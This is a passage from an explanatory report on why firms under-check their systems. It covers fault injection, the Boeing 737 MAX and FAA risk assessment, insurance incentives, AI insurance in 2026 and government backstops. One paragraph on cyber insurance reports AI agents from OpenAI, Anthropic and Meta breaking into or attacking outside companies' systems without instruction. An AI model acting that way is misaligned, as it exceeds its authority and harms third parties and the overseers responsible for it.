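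Fault injection does not depend on honest reporting, and it is much faster than waiting for real failures. Suppose the firm in the running example plants 100 realistic faults in a test copy of its system, and the $3 million check catches 50. Within days, the firm has direct evidence that the check catches about half of such faults. Netflix routinely runs this kind of test, using a program that shuts down its servers at random so that engineers find out whether the service can cope.

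The result is reliable only if the planted faults are well chosen, and the programmers who plant them will tend to think of the same mistakes as those who wrote the tests. CrowdStrike's automated tests, for example, covered only rules with a wildcard in the last position. If the company had planted faults only in those rules, its tests could have caught every one and still missed the error that caused the outage.

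## What did Boeing and its regulator know about the 737 MAX's flight software before the crashes?

In November 2012, while developing its 737 MAX airliner, Boeing simulated a new flight-control system, MCAS, switching on when it shouldn't. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". MCAS later contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

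*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the earlier warnings. The staff chose their evidence after the crashes, from an estimated 600,000 pages of records, so the warnings probably look clearer in the report than they did to engineers at the time.

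### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. It has larger engines than the previous generation, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to compensate. When the nose seemed too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

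MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. If the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again.

In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser further at low speeds. They needed the change to meet a certification requirement on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. But aircraft also fly slowly just after take-off, when pilots have little height to recover from a dive.

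Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. A Lion Air crew did this on 28 October 2018, after a mechanic fitted a faulty sensor. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them what to do. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. On the Ethiopian flight, a sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. All 157 people on board died.

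### The price of simulator training

Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing, which was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, also used the promise of no simulator training to attract other airlines.

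A check costs money, but it may also uncover something that is expensive to admit, and the basic model of verification leaves out this second cost. Suppose a $1 million review of MCAS had a one-in-four chance of leading the FAA to require simulator training, which would cost Boeing $400 million. Boeing would then expect the review to cost it $101 million. Much of that money would go to another firm and wouldn't be a cost to society, as when a firm loses customers to a rival. Boeing therefore had a reason to check too little even if it expected to pay for every crash.

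Several decisions fit this incentive. In June 2013 Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. The same year, an engineer proposed a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because they worried about the cost and thought it might lead to simulator training.

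On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't know about the redesign. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request. In August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. The following month, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the training.

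Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, talked at least one airline out of using simulator training. In December 2017 he told a colleague that such efforts saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Warnings inside Boeing

The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. Boeing recognised in its hazard assessments that a delay of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic, and at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the test pilot's slow response. Boeing found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA and said it was not obliged to.

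One slow response can't show how often airline crews would fail, but Boeing could have estimated the rate by testing more crews. By the rule of three, about 300 crews would have to recover without a failure to show that fewer than 1% fail. If each session cost $5,000, the trial would cost $1.5 million. A much smaller trial could have revealed a serious problem. If half of all crews failed, a test of five crews would have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure.

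Engineers raised other concerns before the first crash:

| Date | What happened | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS | Did not repeat the analysis of possible failures |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an engineer raised concerns about faulty sensor readings | Colleagues, especially test pilots, discounted them |
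| June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague replied that it probably wasn't, though a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the fleet | Planned a fix for 2020 and didn't tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash |

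Different employees knew about different parts of the problem. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS but told the committee he hadn't known that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Teal had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported directly to him.

To save money, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours in 2012 from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which reruns earlier tests after a change. It isn't clear that those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

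Boeing's engineers thought the design was safe because they expected a malfunction to look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault 737 pilots already knew how to handle. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the trained pilot was "part of the system". The recovery on 28 October gives this view some support, though that crew needed a third pilot's help. But if pilots were supposed to be the backup for MCAS, removing MCAS from their manual made them a less reliable backup.

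### Engineers with two employers

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to its manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. Delegation is useful because a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA would otherwise need many more staff.

Delegation also creates a conflict of interest. A representative who reports a problem may delay the programme and annoy their managers, while most of the benefit goes to passengers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

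The representatives noticed some of the problems. One asked the question about a single sensor in 2015, and one raised the concerns about faulty readings in June 2016. But the House committee found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another had agreed in 2013 to the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim. Not all of these omissions broke the rules. Boeing had done some useful verification, but it gave the FAA little assurance because Boeing didn't share its worst results.

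The FAA also failed to share information internally. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* summarises a timeline by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. Boeing didn't submit certification documents describing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, almost two years after it certified the aircraft.

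### The FAA's risk assessment

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down. The order didn't mention MCAS, although an earlier draft had. On 3 December the FAA completed an assessment of the risk that would remain if Boeing never fixed the software. The assessment used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM).

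The assessment assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the order successfully, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. It predicted 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to the newspaper The Columbian. FAA officials expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019, and they let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

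The House committee describes the prediction as one crash about every two years. But that rate is for a fleet of 4,800, and only 387 aircraft were in service by March 2019. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the figure the committee uses, the expected number of crashes among 387 aircraft is

15.4 × 387 ÷ (4,800 × 30) = 0.041 a year

The Columbian gives the life of the fleet as 30 to 40 years, so this is one crash about every 24 to 32 years.

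The chance of another crash before July was therefore only about 2.4%, based on the FAA's numbers. A crash would kill about 190 people, so the expected number of deaths was between four and five. Grounding the fleet would cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars. Some regulators might still have refused to accept the risk, but the decision to wait was at least understandable given these figures.

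The second crash came 97 days after the assessment. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%, so either a very unlikely event occurred or an assumption was wrong.

The most doubtful assumption was that only 1% of crews would fail. By December 2018, two Lion Air crews had faced the malfunction and one had crashed. Those crews hadn't received the FAA's instructions, so the agency could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it had little evidence that 99 in 100 would succeed. The Ethiopian crew crashed after the FAA had issued those instructions.

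The expected number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail. This table keeps the FAA's other assumptions and uses a fleet of 387 throughout, which slightly overstates the risk because the fleet was smaller in December:

| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Crashes a year among 387 aircraft | Chance of a crash within 97 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.04 | 1% |
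| 10% | 154 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 50% | 770 | 2 | 42% |

The FAA may have been roughly right about how often MCAS would malfunction. If it simply multiplied the rate of malfunctions by the share of crews who fail, its figures imply about four malfunctions a year among 387 aircraft. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on three flights in less than five months, in a smaller fleet. The FAA was probably much further off in estimating how crews would perform.

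Congress later asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the method. Their *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found no apparent mechanism for properly assessing how reliable crews are. The FAA's handbook also gave no guidance on uncertainty. Analysts decided for themselves whether to vary an assumption to see how the result changed, and what range to use. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

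The National Academies committee couldn't determine whether these weaknesses caused the error in the 737 MAX assessment, which FAA managers declined to discuss with it. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had once chosen a similar figure for another aircraft problem by asking several FAA pilots. Their estimates varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100.

Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions. But both expected pilots to respond correctly, so both could have been wrong for the same reason. Between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, increasing the fleet by more than half. In January 2019 it also argued that pilots needed only the lowest level of training on MCAS, which was reading printed material. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

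### What the crashes cost

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022), regulators and independent panels identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes. Boeing redesigned the software to use both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once, and the new software was then tested repeatedly to see what would happen when parts failed. Boeing recommended simulator training in January 2020, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again that November.

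By early 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at about $18.6 billion. Of this, $8.3 billion was to compensate airlines, and most of the rest came from slower and more expensive production. The estimate didn't include later criminal settlements or all the payments to families.

Some airlines say Boeing still owes them money. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are suing Boeing, claiming it overstated the aircraft's safety. Investors have sued too, but an appeals court ruled that one of their cases couldn't proceed as a class action, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

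The largest loss to others was the 346 deaths. Most families settled for undisclosed sums, but juries have awarded $28.45 million, $49.5 million and $29 million in three cases, as La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports. Valuing each death at the average of these awards, $35.7 million, gives a total of about $12.3 billion. Adding Boeing's $18.6 billion brings this to nearly $31 billion, excluding airlines' uncompensated losses and the cost to passengers whose flights were cancelled.

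Boeing would have borne about 60% of that total even if it had paid the families nothing. It has paid many of them, so its share of the loss (ϑ) was probably well above half. Boeing could also afford to pay damages, since its shares were worth more than $200 billion before the second crash.

Avoiding simulator training saved Boeing at most about $400 million under the Southwest contract. If a disaster would cost Boeing $18.6 billion, skipping the training made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a disaster by less than about 2.2 percentage points. Boeing's managers probably thought the increase was much smaller than that. As at Knight Capital, badly misjudging the risk explains the company's decisions better than the fact that losses fell on outsiders. But Boeing also had a financial reason not to investigate the risk, and Knight apparently did not.

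The employees who made the decisions had different incentives from the company as a whole. After the aircraft's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The crashes came years later, after he had moved to another programme.

### Prosecution and settlement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for the families of those killed in the crashes.

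The remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, equal to what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty of that size only removes the gain from an offence, and only if prosecutors discover the offence. A firm that thinks it has an even chance of being caught still expects to keep half the saving on average. The other costs of the crashes gave Boeing a much stronger reason to be careful.

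On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Nobody died, but more than a dozen lawsuits followed, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. This was a manufacturing failure unrelated to MCAS, but it suggests that neither the agreement nor the enormous cost of the earlier crashes had fixed Boeing's checking of its own work.

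In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme, which Boeing disputed. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion in payments and investments, and the judge dismissed the case. Some victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026 an appeals court ruled that they had no legal standing to challenge the settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports.

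Boeing has been more willing to accept responsibility in the civil cases. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash at a trial in August 2026. The jury awarded the family $29 million, the latest of the three awards.

### Did the certification follow the rules?

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification of MCAS had complied with FAA regulations. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it hadn't repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. It also hadn't tested in a simulator a failure of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, because it considered that combination extremely improbable. Boeing concluded that neither omission broke any rule, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 also found no violations.

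A year later, the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, defended the aircraft certification system before Congress (Kerley, Kaji and Vann, 2019, *FAA chief tells lawmakers aircraft certification system 'is not broken'*). The House committee's senior Republicans also said that the FAA had followed its process, and that Boeing and the FAA needed to re-evaluate some of the assumptions behind their decisions (Air Freight News, 2020, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*).

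The committee's Democratic staff argued instead that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice within five months, the rules needed to change. Congress passed a reform law in December 2020. Boeing's admission that its pilots had deceived the FAA weakens its claim to have complied, but the admission concerns what the pilots told the officials who set training requirements. It doesn't show that the rules required Boeing to repeat the failure analysis or report the ten-second test. If the rules required neither, Boeing stood to lose up to $400 million by doing more than it had to.

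## Why does insurance not reward firms that check?

Insurance could reward a firm for checking more than the rules require, because an insurer that expects fewer claims can charge less. In the running example, a $3 million check lowers the yearly chance of a $400 million failure from 2% to 1%. An insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay out $8 million a year for a firm without the check and $4 million for a firm with it. Suppose it charges those amounts, which economists call fair premiums because they leave out the insurer's costs and profit. A firm that buys the check then pays $7 million a year for the check and insurance together, instead of $8 million for insurance alone.

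*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several other ways insurers can influence their customers. An insurer can inspect a firm's systems, refuse to cover a firm that lacks a certain control, make the firm pay the first part of any loss, or reject a claim if the firm broke the policy's terms. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research as well. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Legal scholars call all this "regulation by insurance". It reduces harm only if the insurers' efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

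### What the insurer can't see

Suppose half of all firms buy the check, but the insurer can't tell which ones. It expects to pay out an average of $6 million per firm, so it charges every firm $6 million.

| | Premium | Cost of the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer can see; firm checks | $4 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Insurer can see; firm doesn't check | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
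| Insurer can't see; firm checks | $6 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Insurer can't see; firm doesn't check | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |

A firm now gains nothing from the check and saves $3 million by dropping it. As firms drop it, claims rise and the premium increases to $8 million. Every firm then pays $1 million more than it would if they all checked and the insurer could see that they had. This is moral hazard, in which firms take less care because the insurer will bear the loss.

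A single price also affects which firms buy insurance. Suppose some firms always buy the check because their customers insist on it, and that any firm will pay up to $1.5 million more than its expected loss for insurance. The firms that check will pay at most $5.5 million, so they won't buy insurance at $6 million. Only the riskier firms stay insured, and the premium rises to $8 million, a process called adverse selection.

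Better information can reduce both problems. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up then became 30% safer.

Monitoring a car is cheap, but finding out whether a firm has checked its software properly may take skilled engineers weeks. In the running example, this information is worth at most $1 million a year, the difference between the $8 million and $7 million totals. If every amount were a hundredth as large, it would be worth at most $10,000, too little to pay for much of an engineer's time. Insurers therefore tend to inspect large customers and send questionnaires to small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

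Competition between insurers can also discourage inspection. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium the next year without paying for the work.

### Scarce data and shared failures

Large failures are too rare for an insurer to learn from past claims which checks work. Suppose it covers 50 firms that buy a check and 50 that don't. The first group averages one failure every two years, and the second averages one every year. The insurer would need about 46 years of claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By then, firms would have replaced both the software and the check.

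Shared failures also make insurance more expensive. If the insurer covers 100 firms without the check, and they fail independently, it expects two failures and $800 million in claims a year. More than 99% of years will have six failures or fewer, so $2.4 billion is nearly always enough to pay the claims. But if all 100 firms depend on one component that fails in 2% of years, the insurer will owe $40 billion in those years. Claims still average $800 million a year, but investors who wanted a 5% return for keeping $40 billion available would charge $2 billion a year.

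Insurers usually protect themselves by excluding such events or by limiting how much a policy will pay. A limit can give a firm a reason to check, because the firm bears any loss above it. With a $100 million limit, a firm that can pay the other $300 million itself saves $3 million a year by buying the check, which equals the check's price, even if the insurer gives no discount.

Coverage limits do much less to encourage checking when the firm can't pay the losses above them. A firm worth $100 million would lose at most that amount beyond what the insurer pays, so the check saves it only $1 million a year. If the insurer could see the check, a fair discount would save the firm another $1 million, but the firm would still skip the check. In a disaster, the victims would bear the remaining $200 million.

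### Boilers and reactors

Steam boilers are the classic example of successful inspection by an insurer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Boilers suit this approach because an inspector can see corrosion or a stuck valve, there are thousands of similar boilers to learn from, and one explosion doesn't set off the others. Explosions became rarer in the following decades, but better steel and state safety laws also helped, so it's hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

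Nuclear power is a closer match for rare software disasters, because its insurers also have very few accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants it covers. They give each plant an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with a safety index compiled by the industry. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, though it doesn't prove that the surcharges made any plant safer.

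Unlike most insurers, the pool covers a few very large customers, so a thorough inspection is worth the cost. It also has a monopoly on some of the insurance that plants must buy, so a rival can't take a customer that the pool has helped to make safer.

A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. A government study had estimated one every 20,000. According to Trout, later accident data showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate. But premiums may include an extra amount for uncertainty, so the insurers may have believed the risk was somewhat lower than their premiums implied.

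Trout finds a similar pattern in pollution insurance. The insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, it has little benefit and may even make firms more careless.

### The history of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from computer attacks and stolen data. Insurers sold the first policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2002 California passed a law requiring firms to tell people whose data had been stolen. Those people could then sue, and firms wanted insurance to pay for the lawsuits.

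In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped insurers would work out which security measures were effective and give discounts to firms that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this didn't happen. Most insurers base premiums on a firm's revenue and industry, so better security does little to lower them.

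Insurers ask firms many questions about their security, but the answers can be misleading. For example, a firm may truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

Insurers also lacked good data. Firms didn't have to report many kinds of attack, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply. Because the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't explain it, though Trout blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021.

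Insurers sometimes have a reason not to collect better data. If an insurer investigates an attack in detail, the victims' lawyers may obtain the report and use it against the insurer's customer. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm, but also by making harm harder to prove. Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

Cyber insurance has still been profitable. In 2017, despite two very damaging worldwide attacks, American insurers' cyber claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout takes this and similar figures as evidence that insurers price the total risk fairly well. But in the running example, an insurer that charges every firm $6 million also prices the total risk correctly, and it gives no firm a reason to check. Trout accepts that the industry's overall results are weak evidence of how well it prices individual firms' risk.

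### Could AI insurance do better?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. AI systems are even harder to assess than ordinary computer networks, there is little data on the harm they cause, and many firms rely on the same few models. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports rather than wait for insurers to demand them.

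Trout agrees that insurers will struggle to price an individual AI firm's risk, but thinks they can still reduce harm. An insurer can require a control without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk, as many cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff answer this kind of argument by saying that insurers have had trouble identifying the most important controls and making sure customers maintain them.

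Trout also argues that even a crude premium can discourage firms from using a risky system too widely. If a firm worth $100 million had to pay $8 million for full cover, it would run the unchecked system in the example only if doing so earned more than $8 million a year, rather than $2 million. But a premium based only on the firm's size wouldn't give it a reason to check.

The main disagreement is whether a government could create a better insurance market than the one for cyber risks. Trout proposes a single specialist insurer, preferably owned by the leading AI developers, that would cover only catastrophes. Each developer would have to carry about $2 billion or more of cover. Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government intervention, and thinks that requiring many firms to buy small, general policies would achieve very little.

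Whether insurance rewards firms that check depends largely on whether an insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones at a reasonable cost. The leading AI developers, like nuclear plants, are few and large, so inspecting them in detail could be worthwhile. But they release new models every few months, while a reactor's design changes little over decades. They also employ most of the people who understand the models. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the insurer, as nuclear operators have done.

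Comparing premiums for firms of the same size in the same industry would give better evidence. If firms that check more pay less, and later make fewer claims, insurance is rewarding useful checking. Schwarcz and Wolff's account suggests that under most cyber insurance, firms that check more don't pay less. AI insurance is too new for anyone to have made this comparison. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

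### The AI market in late 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI was common and don't mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. This is called "silent" cover.

Many insurers are now trying to exclude those losses. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of these, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

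CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and that regulators have approved over 80% of requests. These insurers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by AIUC and researchers from other organisations, adds Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance. W.R. Berkley's wording is especially broad. It excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentions AI.

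An insurer that is permitted to use an exclusion may not have used it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives a rough idea of the number in use. Brokers are telling businesses to check their cover, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

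Cyber insurers have been more cautious about excluding AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies without being instructed to. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports no damage from these incidents, but the incidents led insurers such as MSIG, QBE and Beazley to review their policy wording.

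Most cyber policies pay only after a security event, such as someone getting into a system without permission. If a firm gives an AI agent access to its network to fix security flaws and the agent exposes customers' data, the firm suffers a loss, but there may have been no attacker or unauthorised access. Claims Journal found that insurers were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to such cases rather than excluding them. Some were discussing narrower exclusions, such as one for a fault in a single AI model that harms many firms at once. ISO has confirmed that it is drafting exclusions for AI agents.

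### Specialist AI insurers

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and some require tests. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer. To get cover, a firm must have its AI agents certified against a safety standard called AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. The German insurer Munich Re agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the AI system does worse. Beazley asks customers how they manage their AI systems, which is closer to the questionnaires that cyber insurers use.

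Other insurers say more about what they cover than about how they test. Armilla covers up to $25 million for problems such as false answers and poor performance. Testudo, which began selling policies in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI.

AIUC's requirement gives a firm a direct reason to check, because the firm can't buy the policy without passing AIUC's tests. AIUC also has money at risk if the tests are poor. But it earns nothing from firms it turns away, so it has some reason to make the tests easier. Nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses.

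Figures for how many firms have bought AI cover are also missing. CSIS cites a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, but these answers don't show how many bought it. CSIS names only one AIUC customer, the voice AI company ElevenLabs. It also cites AIUC's estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, but AIUC has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells explicit AI cover.

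Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, say only "tiny bits" of explicit AI insurance exist so far. They think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already cover some losses and a specialist market will grow, as one did for cyber risks. Even the size of the cyber insurance market is uncertain, since they value the American market alone at $16.5 billion, while Munich Re values the global market at just under $15 billion.

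The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover their possible losses. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it covers. A captive can set money aside for a disaster, but it doesn't give an outsider a financial reason to inspect the firm.

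CSIS argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" and that firms will adopt AI more slowly if they can't insure it. Exclusions could also lead some large firms to check more. In the running example, a firm that could pay the whole $400 million would skip the check if it had full cover at a flat $6 million, but buy it if it had no insurance. When a firm can't pay, exclusions mostly leave victims with less compensation. The CSIS report recommends a system of licensed AI verifiers developed by Fathom, which funded the report.

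### Would a government backstop weaken the motive to check?

A backstop is a government's promise to pay for losses that are too large for private insurers. The United States created one for nuclear accidents in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Cyber insurers have asked for one too, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it isn't clear which losses a cyber backstop would cover or what the government would ask for in return.

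The effect on checking depends on who pays for the backstop. Suppose an insurer covers the first $100 million of the loss in the running example, charges a fair premium and can see whether the firm checks. The firm could afford to pay the other $300 million.

| Who pays the other $300 million | What the $3 million check saves the firm each year |
|---|---|
| The firm | $4 million |
| The government, free of charge | $1 million |
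| The government, for a fair premium that depends on checking | $4 million |
| Ten firms, in equal shares | $1.3 million |

The check is profitable if the firm pays a fair premium for its backstop, but not if the backstop is free. When ten firms share the cost, the check is also unprofitable for the firm that buys it, but it saves the other nine a total of $2.7 million a year, so they have a good reason to make checking a condition of joining the pool.

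The nuclear backstop works partly like the pool of ten. Each operator buys private insurance, the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government backs both. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The report warns that the terrorism backstop works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

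CSIS also prefers the nuclear model, but says AI would be harder to cover. A nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred known plants, while a fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of firms. The law would have to define exactly which failures counted. After a 2017 cyberattack, for example, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over about $1.4 billion because the insurers said the attack was an act of war.

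A government backstop can increase checking if it persuades insurers to enter a market they would otherwise avoid. Individual insurers refused to cover nuclear plants, but they began inspecting the plants after forming a pool. A government could also make certain checks a condition of its support. Without a formal backstop, firms may still expect a rescue, and the government then bears some of the risk without being able to set conditions in advance.

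Trout expects the worst results from funds that only compensate victims. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a company that works hard to prevent spills pays the same rate as one that doesn't.

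## Do firms check more after a disaster, and do any do so before one?

Insurance premiums rarely depend on how well a firm checks its systems, so many firms may learn what checking is worth only when something fails. Researchers have tested this mostly by studying data breaches, which American firms often have to disclose. A firm that spends more on checking after a failure may not spend the money well or sustain the increase.

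### Security spending in hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared hospitals that bought security before a breach with hospitals that bought it afterwards. The sample covered 2,386 American hospitals over five years, according to Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

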